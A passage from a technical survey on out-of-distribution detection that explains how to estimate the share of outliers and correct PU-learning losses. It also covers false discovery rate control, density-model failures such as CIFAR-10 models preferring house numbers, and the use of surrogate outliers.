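If π′ is at least π, the candidate is a genuine density, a mixture of p_out and p_in. If π′ is below π*, the candidate is negative somewhere. In the running example with π′ = 0.05, it is negative for all x below 0.65. To avoid estimating densities, the method represents each distribution by the averages of a large family of smooth functions under that distribution. It then measures how far the candidate is from the nearest genuine distribution. As π′ falls, this distance stays near zero at first, and the estimate is the value of π′ where it begins to rise steeply.

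Their guarantee requires a function in the family that is close to its minimum for nearly all outliers and clearly higher on average for in-distribution inputs. If the function reaches that minimum on the outliers, the error again shrinks like 1/√min(m,n). The theory assumes a suitable cutoff for "steeply", but in practice Ramaswamy and colleagues set it by rule of thumb. Their published algorithm also has a limitation for outlier detection: to save time, it searches only for known-component shares up to 0.9, so it cannot return a π below 0.1.

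Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, return to the lower bound and let a neural network choose the region. Their Best Bin Estimation works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to separate clean in-distribution inputs from the log.
2. On held-out data, consider the inputs that score as most clearly in-distribution, for every possible cutoff.
3. For each cutoff, divide the share of the log in this top bin by the share of clean inputs in it, and add a margin that grows as the bin gets smaller.
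4. Choose the cutoff with the lowest total. The ratio there, without the margin, estimates 1−π.

The margin keeps the method from choosing a tiny bin whose ratio is low by chance. If some cutoff leaves a bin with in-distribution inputs and no outliers, the error in the estimate of π shrinks like 1/√n when both samples have size n. The classifier does not have to be calibrated or optimal. If every bin contains outliers, the estimate is too low even with unlimited data.

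Garg and colleagues also alternate between estimating and training, a procedure they call (TED)ⁿ. After each estimate, they discard the share of the log that looks most in-distribution and train the classifier against the rest. The table shows absolute errors when the true proportion is 0.5.

| Task | Network | (TED)ⁿ | Best Bin alone | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | ResNet | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.168 |
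| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | Fully connected | 0.225 | 0.177 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | ResNet | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.331 |
| MNIST, ones against sevens | Fully connected | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Film reviews, positive against negative | BERT | 0.008 | 0.011 | – |

Best Bin alone had the advantage of using labelled data to choose the best point to stop training, and (TED)ⁿ did not. The choice of network matters as much as the choice of estimator, because a weak classifier finds no pure bin. It is hard to tell from these errors how accurate the estimates would be when outliers are rare. An error of 0.026 is small when π is 0.5 but more than twice the true value when π is 0.01.

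### When irreducibility fails

If outliers overlap the in-distribution data everywhere, these estimators converge to π* at best, which is too low. Zhu and colleagues show what additional knowledge would correct this. Let s be the highest probability that any input has of being in-distribution. Then

1 − π = s·(1 − π*)

With the half-and-half outliers, π* is 0.1 and s is 0.889, so 1 − π = 0.8, which gives the true π of 0.2. The developer could estimate s by having someone label the most ordinary-looking inputs in the log. If 11% of them are outliers, s is about 0.89.

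The general method needs only an upper bound on the probability that each input is in-distribution. It keeps each input in the log with a probability equal to that bound, applies an existing estimator to the inputs it kept, and multiplies the estimated in-distribution share by the fraction kept. With unlimited data, even a loose bound can't increase the estimator's bias, and a bound that is tight in the right place removes it.

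Zhu and colleagues tried this with four existing estimators in ten settings where irreducibility fails, and the average error fell in 38 of the 40 comparisons. On simulated gamma-ray data, the error of Ramaswamy and colleagues' method fell from 0.163 to 0.042. The upper bounds came from knowledge specific to each application, such as the physics of background radiation, and comparable knowledge may not be available for outlier detection.

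*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with an assumption about how features relate, such as that two features are independent among outliers. The developer subtracts a candidate in-distribution share from the log, as Ramaswamy and colleagues do, and checks whether the two features are uncorrelated in what remains.

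For example, suppose each input has two independent features, each distributed as in the running example, and π = 0.1. Subtracting with π′ = 0.2 leaves an equal mixture of in-distribution inputs and outliers, in which the features have a covariance of 1 because outliers have high values for both. With π′ = 0.05, the covariance is −8. It is zero only at π′ = 0.1. The argument doesn't depend on the minimum of r(x), so it also works where the distributions overlap everywhere.

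On four datasets with 2,000 inputs in each sample, Hirose and colleagues' estimates had average errors between 0.013 and 0.053, compared with 0.027 to 0.077 for the best of three older estimators. They had altered all four datasets to satisfy their assumption and violate irreducibility. On unaltered data from two other experiments, the errors were between 0.018 and 0.050, but the researchers used labelled data to find suitable pairs of features.

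Unlike irreducibility, the independence assumption can be tested without labels. With 500 inputs in each of two mixed samples, the test rejected independence 4% of the time when it held and 57% of the time when the features had a correlation of 0.2. With 2,000 inputs, it rejected independence for the correlated features 99% of the time. With many features, the number of pairs to test also becomes a problem.

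### Correcting a training loss

A classifier trained to distinguish clean inputs from logged inputs learns the right ranking but not the posterior outlier probability. Learning from positive and unlabelled data (PU learning) uses π to correct the loss. The positive class is the one with a clean sample, here the in-distribution inputs.

Let ℓ_out(x) be the loss at x if x is an outlier and ℓ_in(x) the loss if it is in-distribution. The developer would like to minimise

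(1−π)·E_in[ℓ_in] + π·E_out[ℓ_out]

but has no sample for the second term. The log supplies it, since an average over the log is a weighted average over the two groups:

π·E_out[ℓ_out] = E_mix[ℓ_out] − (1−π)·E_in[ℓ_out]

Substituting gives the corrected loss:

(1−π)·E_in[ℓ_in] + E_mix[ℓ_out] − (1−π)·E_in[ℓ_out]

It treats the whole log as outliers and then subtracts the expected contribution of the in-distribution inputs in it. If the developer uses π′ instead of π, the optimal output under log loss is

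q(x) = 1 − (1−π′)·p_in(x)/p_mix(x)

wherever this is positive. The table shows the effect in the running example, where the true π is 0.1. The threshold is the point where q reaches one half.

| π′ used | q at x = 0 | q at x = 3 | Threshold on x | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 | 2.15 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 2.10 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 1.97 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 15.9% |

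An estimate that is too high inflates the probabilities, mostly for ordinary inputs, but leaves the ranking intact. An estimate below π* can destroy part of the ranking. With π′ = 0.05, the formula for q is negative for every x below 0.65, a range that contains 74% of in-distribution inputs. The loss can then fall without limit as q approaches zero in that range, and the optimum no longer ranks the inputs there.

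Even with the right π, memorising can drive the sample version of this difference below zero, as with the least-squares loss earlier. Le and colleagues describe the same kind of correction, from Kiryo and colleagues (2017):

(1−π)·E_in[ℓ_in] + max(0, E_mix[ℓ_out] − (1−π)·E_in[ℓ_out])

Le and colleagues adapt this to anomaly detection with a few labelled outliers. They estimate the loss on the log's in-distribution inputs by subtracting the outliers' expected contribution. Their method also treats π as known.

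Garg and colleagues avoid the subtraction. Before each pass through the data, they discard the share 1−π of the log that looks most in-distribution and treat the rest as outliers. With the true π, a ResNet trained this way classified 82.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in the five-against-five task, compared with 77.2% for the non-negative loss. Estimating π during training gave 82.7%. Accuracy fell when they also used the estimate to weight the loss, and they attribute this to bias in the early estimates.

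### Limiting false discoveries without knowing π

Statisticians face the same estimation problem when they test thousands of hypotheses at once, such as whether each of many genes responds to a treatment. In their two-groups model, each measurement comes from a null distribution if there is no effect and from another distribution if there is one. This is the mixture outlier model with in-distribution inputs as the nulls. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin and Long, 2018) uses this connection to estimate π by reducing each input to a classifier's output and applying a method from multiple testing.

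The probability that a measurement is null given its value is the local false discovery rate. Here it is one minus the posterior outlier probability:

(1−π)·p_in(x)/p_mix(x)

At x = 3 in the running example with π = 0.1, it is 0.14. A developer who knows nothing about π can set it to zero in this formula and get an upper limit of 0.16. A lower bound on π is therefore enough to bound false discoveries from above. When outliers are rare, even the trivial lower bound of zero gives a limit close to the true value.

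Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, turn this into a detector called AdaDetect. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are in-distribution, counting the share as zero when the detector flags nothing. Given a batch of m unlabelled inputs, it has four steps:

1. Split the clean sample into a training part and a calibration part of size ℓ.
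2. Train a classifier to separate the training part from a pool of the calibration part and the batch. The score is the estimated probability of belonging to the pool.
3. Compute the conformal p-value of each input in the batch, with the calibration part as the held-out inputs.
4. Find the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are no higher than αk/m, and flag the inputs with p-values up to that limit. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from multiple testing.

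The pooling in step 2 lets the classifier learn from the outliers in the batch without biasing the comparison in step 3. Training doesn't distinguish the calibration inputs from the rest of the pool, so the classifier can't systematically give them lower scores than the in-distribution inputs in the batch. The guarantee therefore holds for finite samples and any classifier that ignores the order of the pool. A poor classifier lowers the detection rate, but the limit still holds. Earlier detectors that applied the same procedure to conformal p-values learned their scores only from clean data, so they could not adapt to the outliers in the batch.

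The last two steps amount to estimating the share of false flags at each threshold as if the whole batch were in-distribution, then choosing the lowest threshold where that estimate is at most α. With α = 0.2, the ideal score and large samples, the threshold in the running example is about x = 2.4. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with 100 outliers, the detector correctly flags about 35 outliers and falsely flags about 8 in-distribution inputs. The actual share of false flags is 18%, below the 20% limit, because only 90% of the batch is in-distribution.

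A variant recovers the unused 2 percentage points by dividing α by an estimate of 1−π:

(1 + number of p-values of at least λ) / (m·(1−λ))

where λ is a fixed cutoff between 0 and 1. Apart from the added 1, this is the share of the batch that a detector passes divided by the share of clean inputs it passes, the same ratio as in the lower bound on π. With λ = ½ in the running example it is about 0.905, which matches the bound of 0.095 from flagging x above 0. Marandon and colleagues prove that this variant also keeps the false discovery rate below α.

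AdaDetect requires the clean inputs and the in-distribution part of the batch to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift would violate this. The limit on the false share applies to the average over many batches, so the share in any one batch can be higher. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(ℓ+1), so flagging just one input takes a large calibration sample, about 5,000 inputs when m = 1,000 and α = 0.2. But enlarging the calibration sample dilutes the outliers in the pool. With ℓ = m, which Marandon and colleagues recommend, a batch with 10% outliers becomes a pool with 5%.

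## What happens when the real outliers differ from the assumed ones?

A wrong assumption about the outliers can be harmless, or it can make the detector miss nearly all of them. From here on, q_out is the outlier density the developer assumed, or the density of the surrogate outliers used in training, and p_out is still the density of the real outliers. The ratio q_out/p_in is the best score against q_out. It is also the best against p_out if it ranks inputs in the same order as p_out/p_in, and nearly the best if the two outlier densities are close. If neither condition holds, the ratio can detect the real outliers less accurately than random guessing would.

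### A bound on the lost detection rate

Since the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the outliers, only the detection rate can suffer. How much it can suffer depends on the total variation distance between the two outlier densities,

TV = ½ ∫ |p_out(x) − q_out(x)| dx

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

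Let D_p(φ) and D_q(φ) be the detection rates of a detector φ on outliers from p_out and q_out. Because φ(x) is always between 0 and 1, the two rates differ by at most TV. Let φ_p and φ_q be the Neyman–Pearson detectors for the two densities at the same false-alarm rate. Then

D_p(φ_p) ≤ D_q(φ_p) + TV

D_q(φ_p) + TV ≤ D_q(φ_q) + TV

D_q(φ_q) + TV ≤ D_p(φ_q) + 2TV

The first and third lines replace one outlier density with the other. The second holds because no detector has a higher detection rate than φ_q on outliers from q_out. So the detector built for the wrong density loses at most 2TV in detection rate. The same argument works for AUROC, which is also an average over outliers of a number between 0 and 1. For each outlier, that number is the share of in-distribution inputs that score lower, counting ties as half.

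The detection rate can fall short of the best achievable by almost 2TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the assumed and real outlier distributions. Suppose two inputs, a and b, each make up 5% of in-distribution data, and the false-alarm limit is 5%, so the detector can flag only one of them. The developer assumes that 50.1% of outliers are a and 49.9% are b, so the detector flags a. If the real shares are 40% and 60%, it catches 40% of outliers, while flagging b would catch 60%. The loss is 20 percentage points, and 2TV is 20.2.

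The loss is usually much smaller. In the next table, the developer assumes that outliers come from N(2,1), as in the running example, and flags x > 1.645.

| Real outliers | TV | Largest loss the bound allows | Best possible detection rate | Actual detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% N(2,1), 5% N(−2,1) | 0.05 | 10 points | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| N(2,4) | 0.32 | 65 points | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| N(1,1) | 0.38 | 77 points | 25.9% | 25.9% |
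| N(−2,1) | 0.95 | no limit | 63.9% | 0.01% |

The bound is informative only in the first row. It doesn't distinguish the harmless error in the third row from a serious one, because it measures only how far apart the outlier densities are, not whether they rank inputs differently.

### When the ranking survives

If inliers follow N(0,1) and outliers follow N(m,1), the log-ratio is mx − m²/2. This rises with x for every m above 0, so a developer who knows only that outliers are shifted upwards can rank inputs by x and get the best detector at every false-alarm rate.

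The values of the ratio are still wrong. If the developer assumes m = 2 and the truth is m = 1, they would expect to detect 63.9% of outliers but would actually detect 25.9%. With π = 0.1, they would compute an outlier probability of 0.86 at x = 3 instead of the correct 0.58. A threshold based on costs would therefore be wrong, although one based on the false-alarm rate would be right.

If m is negative, the log-ratio falls as x rises, so the developer's score ranks inputs exactly backwards. For m = −2 its AUROC is 0.079, which is one minus the 0.921 it achieves for m = 2.

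### Preparing for several kinds of outlier

A developer who does not know which way the outliers will be shifted can assume an equal mixture of N(2,1) and N(−2,1). The ratio is then

r(x) = ½e^(2x−2) + ½e^(−2x−2)

which rises with |x|. The best detector for this mixture is therefore the earlier one based on rarity, with its AUROC of 0.855 and detection rate of 51.6%, now on outliers from either side. Compared with ranking by x, this gives up 12 percentage points of detection on one side to gain almost 52 on the other.

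In an averaged outlier model, the developer gives each candidate outlier density p_i a weight w_i and uses the mixture Σw_i p_i(x) as q_out. A detector's detection rate on the mixture is the weighted average of its detection rates on the candidates, so the Neyman–Pearson detector for the mixture has the highest possible average at a given false-positive rate. It may still detect few outliers from a candidate with a small weight.

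The alternative is to maximise the lowest detection rate. This also leads to a ratio test against a mixture, but with particular weights. Suppose the best detector for some mixture detects the same share of outliers from every candidate. Any other detector's lowest rate is at most its average rate over the mixture, which is at most this detector's average. This detector's average is also its lowest rate, because its rates are all equal, so no other detector has a higher lowest rate. Statisticians call such a mixture least favourable.

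In the example with centres at 2 and −2, the least favourable weights are equal because the two candidates are mirror images. Moving the second centre to −3 makes the weights unequal, as the following detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate show.

| Assumed outliers | Rate on N(2,1) | Rate on N(−3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| N(2,1) only | 63.9% | below 0.01% |
| Equal mixture | 55% | 82% |
| Least favourable mixture | 62.5% | 62.5% |

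The least favourable mixture puts about 90% of its weight on N(2,1), the candidate that is harder to detect. This weighting is sensible if the developer has no idea which kind of outlier will occur. If both kinds are equally likely, the equal mixture catches more outliers overall, 69% compared with 62.5%.

Neither approach works without a restricted list of candidates. If the list includes densities arbitrarily close to p_in, no detector with a 5% false-alarm rate is guaranteed to detect more than 5% of outliers, which is the rate achieved by flagging 5% of inputs at random. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result about any score that leaves some uncertainty about which input produced it. For each such score, there is an outlier distribution that differs from p_in but gives the score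 the same distribution, so the score cannot detect those outliers better than chance.

Suppose in-distribution inputs follow N(0,1), and outliers follow the same distribution with every negative value made positive. The score |x| then has the same distribution for both, so its AUROC is 0.5. The true density ratio is 2 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores makes sense only after specifying which outlier distributions matter.

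### Low density is also an assumption about outliers

Flagging inputs with a low p_in is the ratio test for uniform outliers, so it still assumes an outlier density. Zhang and Wischik trace this view to Christopher Bishop, who suggested a constant outlier density in 1994.

The earlier example of outliers packed around zero showed that low density fails when outliers lie closer to the centre than the data does. For outliers from N(0,0.25), whose standard deviation is 0.5, the true ratio is

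r(x) = 2e^(−1.5x²)

so the inputs nearest zero are the most suspicious. The ratio has an AUROC of 0.705 and low density has 0.295, because the two rankings are exact opposites.

A better estimate of p_in would not help here, and in some cases it makes detection worse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using the same two distributions as the running example. They model the in-distribution data as N(μ,1) and flag inputs with low density under the model. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855. The incorrect value μ = −1 raises it to 0.919, and it approaches the maximum of 0.921 as μ goes to minus infinity. When the model is centred far to the left, its density falls with x wherever there is data, so ranking inputs by low density orders them by x, as the true ratio does.

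The earlier change of sensor scale showed that low density also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a reversible change of coordinates can give every input almost any density the developer chooses, including the same density for all inputs. In the running example, replacing x with Φ(x), the share of in-distribution inputs below x, makes p_in uniform between 0 and 1. Scoring by low density then gives an AUROC of 0.5, while the ratio still gives 0.921. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) uses the same transformation to make density-based searches fail.

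Such cases don't require an odd choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which nearly all pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. However, the near-black pixels spread over a thousand times as much of the colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. Low density flags only the dark grey pixels. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the densities are equal only if it is 1/1001.)

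### Why density models preferred house numbers

In the best-known failure of low density as an outlier score, a density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured this in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

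| Training data | New images of the same kind | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | house numbers, 2.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | handwritten digits, 1.83 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house-number images a higher log density than CIFAR-10 images, by an average of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of each image. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

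Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the means and variances of the pixels. Images of house numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, just as outliers drawn from N(0, 0.25) vary less than data drawn from N(0, 1). On this account, low density would be the wrong score even if the density estimates were accurate.

Zhang and colleagues blame poor density estimates instead. They find it implausible that even unlimited samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution would include a house number. If they are right, the true density of a house number is zero, and a perfect model would detect every one. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of this assumption because even slight random noise on the pixels would make every image possible under both distributions. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) offer a reason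 for poor estimates in normalizing flows, which learn local correlations between pixels that are common to many kinds of image.

The two explanations lead to different remedies, either better density models or a different score. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for changing the score. When they fitted mixtures of bell curves to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier and then deliberately worsened the fit, detection steadily improved. Among density models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those that fitted faces better did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 images better. A perfect model might still succeed, but these results show that a closer fit does not guarantee better detection.

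### Density in a latent space

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* keeps low density as the score but computes it from a trained classifier's internal features, often called a latent space, instead of from pixels. It argues that pixels may be the wrong space, and that outliers may be closer to uniform in the latent space. The experiments use a diffusion model fitted to the features of a small classifier to compute each input's density. The table shows AUROCs for outliers that resemble the in-distribution data and for those that do not. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

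| Score | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different | ImageNet-200, similar | ImageNet-200, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density from diffusion model | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Density from one bell curve | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Best of six other detectors | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.837 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, scoring by density came close to the best detectors, and the diffusion model did much better than a single bell curve. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion model was barely better than guessing for outliers similar to the training data. The paper suggests the model was too small for 200 classes. That would explain why the bell curve did better, but not why the bell curve was so far behind the best detectors.

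The paper also conjectures that some change of coordinates always makes the outliers uniform. This is easy in one dimension. In the running example, the new coordinate is Φ(x − 2), the share of outliers below x. The in-distribution density in this coordinate is p_in(x)/p_out(x) = 1/r(x), so ranking points by low density is the same as ranking them by the density ratio. But a developer has to know p_out to find this coordinate. The case for using density in a latent space therefore depends on whether the outliers are nearly uniform there, and experiments on one set of outliers cannot establish this for another.

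### Proxies for the outlier density

Zhang and Wischik reinterpret many detectors as ratio tests with a proxy for p_out. Besides a constant density, they list five proxies:

- **Auxiliary images.** A large, varied collection of photographs supplies surrogate outliers, as in outlier exposure.
- **Perturbed inputs.** Random changes to in-distribution images destroy the objects but are meant to preserve the background. If both densities treat the background alike, it cancels in the ratio.
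- **Compressors.** If a general-purpose compressor needs L(x) bits for an image, the proxy density is proportional to 2^(−L(x)). Simple images have a high density under this proxy.
- **Local features.** A density model that sees only small patches supplies the proxy, so outliers have the right textures but the wrong overall structure.
- **Labels.** A classifier's uncertainty, measured by the entropy H(x) of its class probabilities, corresponds to a proxy proportional to e^(H(x))·p_in(x).

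Using a compressor as a proxy for the outlier density can reverse the ranking that the model's density gives on its own. At the rates that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, a density model needs about 10,600 bits for a typical CIFAR-10 image and 7,300 for a house number. Suppose a compressor needs 15,000 bits for the CIFAR-10 image and 9,000 for the house number. The base-2 logarithm of the density ratio is the model's bits minus the compressor's, up to a constant, so it is −4,400 for the CIFAR-10 image and −1,700 for the house number. The house number therefore has the higher outlier score, even though the model gives it a higher density.

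Each proxy fails on different inputs. With the label-based proxy, r(x) is proportional to e^(H(x)), so an outlier that the classifier confidently assigns to a class looks in-distribution. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may be confident about an aeroplane that has a feature distinguishing the two animals. The proxy also makes ambiguous in-distribution images look like outliers. For ImageNet images that show objects from several classes, scores based on uncertainty separated them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

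Using low density as the outlier score corresponds to training a classifier against uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a classifier can separate photographs from random static without learning much about how one kind of photograph differs from another. Training against auxiliary photographs is therefore more promising, and Zhang and Wischik note that it has worked better than training against altered in-distribution images. They suspect that auxiliary photographs resemble the test outliers more closely or overlap with them, and they leave open how well training on any proxy works for new outliers.

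### OpenImages as surrogates for CIFAR-10

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and OpenImages, a large and varied photo collection, as the surrogate outliers. One of their detectors is a two-way classifier that shares a network with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Its score follows the density ratio for the surrogates, while the outlier exposure score also depends on class confidence. The combined score multiplies the shared network's in-distribution probability by its highest class probability. The figures are FPR95, the share of outliers accepted.

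| Test outliers | No surrogates | Two-way classifier | Outlier exposure | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages (new images) | 63.7% | 0.04% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Tiny web images | 53.4% | 53.9% | 42.3% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 77.5% | 54.1% | 58.8% |

When the outliers are new images from OpenImages, as assumed, the two-way classifier is almost perfect and clearly better than outlier exposure, as the theory predicts. When they come from CIFAR-100, it accepts 77.5% of them, which is worse than an ordinary classifier trained without surrogates. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny web images, so features that distinguish OpenImages from CIFAR-10 may be missing from CIFAR-100.

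Sharing the network helped. A two-way classifier trained separately accepted none of the OpenImages outliers but 83.8% of the CIFAR-100 images. Its training rewarded learning about the CIFAR-10 classes only where this helped it recognise OpenImages.

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the two-way classifier accepted fewer house numbers than outlier exposure did (10.8% versus 47.4%) but more CIFAR-10 images (95.3% versus 84.6%). Over five combinations of in-distribution data and surrogates, the two methods nearly tied, with acceptance rates of 18.89% for the two-way classifier and 19.53% for outlier exposure. The rate was 18.35% for the combined score and 60.83% for ordinary classifiers without surrogates.

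These averages strongly support using surrogates, but not choosing one score over another. They also depend on the mix of test sets. The average for CIFAR-10 includes two kinds of artificial noise and a set of classroom photographs, on which all three methods trained with surrogates made no errors. A developer who expects outliers like CIFAR-100 would learn little from that average.

### How close the surrogates need to be

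Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that detection became worse as the distance between the surrogates and the test outliers grew, measured in a network's internal features. Using more surrogates did not help. On six common test sets for CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised the average AUROC from 0.934 to 0.986, but replacing those images with YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photographs, brought no further improvement.

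Suitable surrogates were harder to find for larger photographs. The table shows AUROCs for unfamiliar ImageNet classes and unfamiliar bird species, in each case on the easier of two test sets.

| Surrogates | Unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| YFCC15M | 0.794 | 0.752 |

Using photographs of scenes as the assumed outliers slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar objects but made the detection of unfamiliar birds much worse. Even a varied collection of assumed outliers can therefore make detection worse.

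Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra outlier class. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the outlier class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also found that the directions in a large network's features that best separated ImageNet from one set of outliers made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

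Training against surrogates can also make a classifier less accurate. When Li and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on altered images of familiar objects, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Training a classifier to be uncertain about the surrogates seems to make it uncertain about unusual in-distribution inputs too.

Taking the surrogates from the same source as the in-distribution data removes some irrelevant differences but does not make the task easy. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as surrogates. Outlier exposure accepted 69.2% of the test outliers, with an AUROC of 0.858. The paper's own method reduced the share accepted to 63.6% but lowered AUROC to 0.808, so the choice between the two depends on the false-alarm rate that the developer can accept.

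Because overlap has such a large effect, some researchers now rule it out when they test detectors. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides its outliers into those that resemble the in-distribution data and those that do not. When one group is used for testing, surrogates are drawn only from the other. Otherwise, the paper argues, a model could memorise features of the test datasets, which would inflate its AUROC. This is the right precaution for measuring how well a detector handles unforeseen outliers. A developer who has examples of the outliers a system will encounter in use should still train on them, because a q_out closer to p_out gives a tighter limit on the loss in detection rate.
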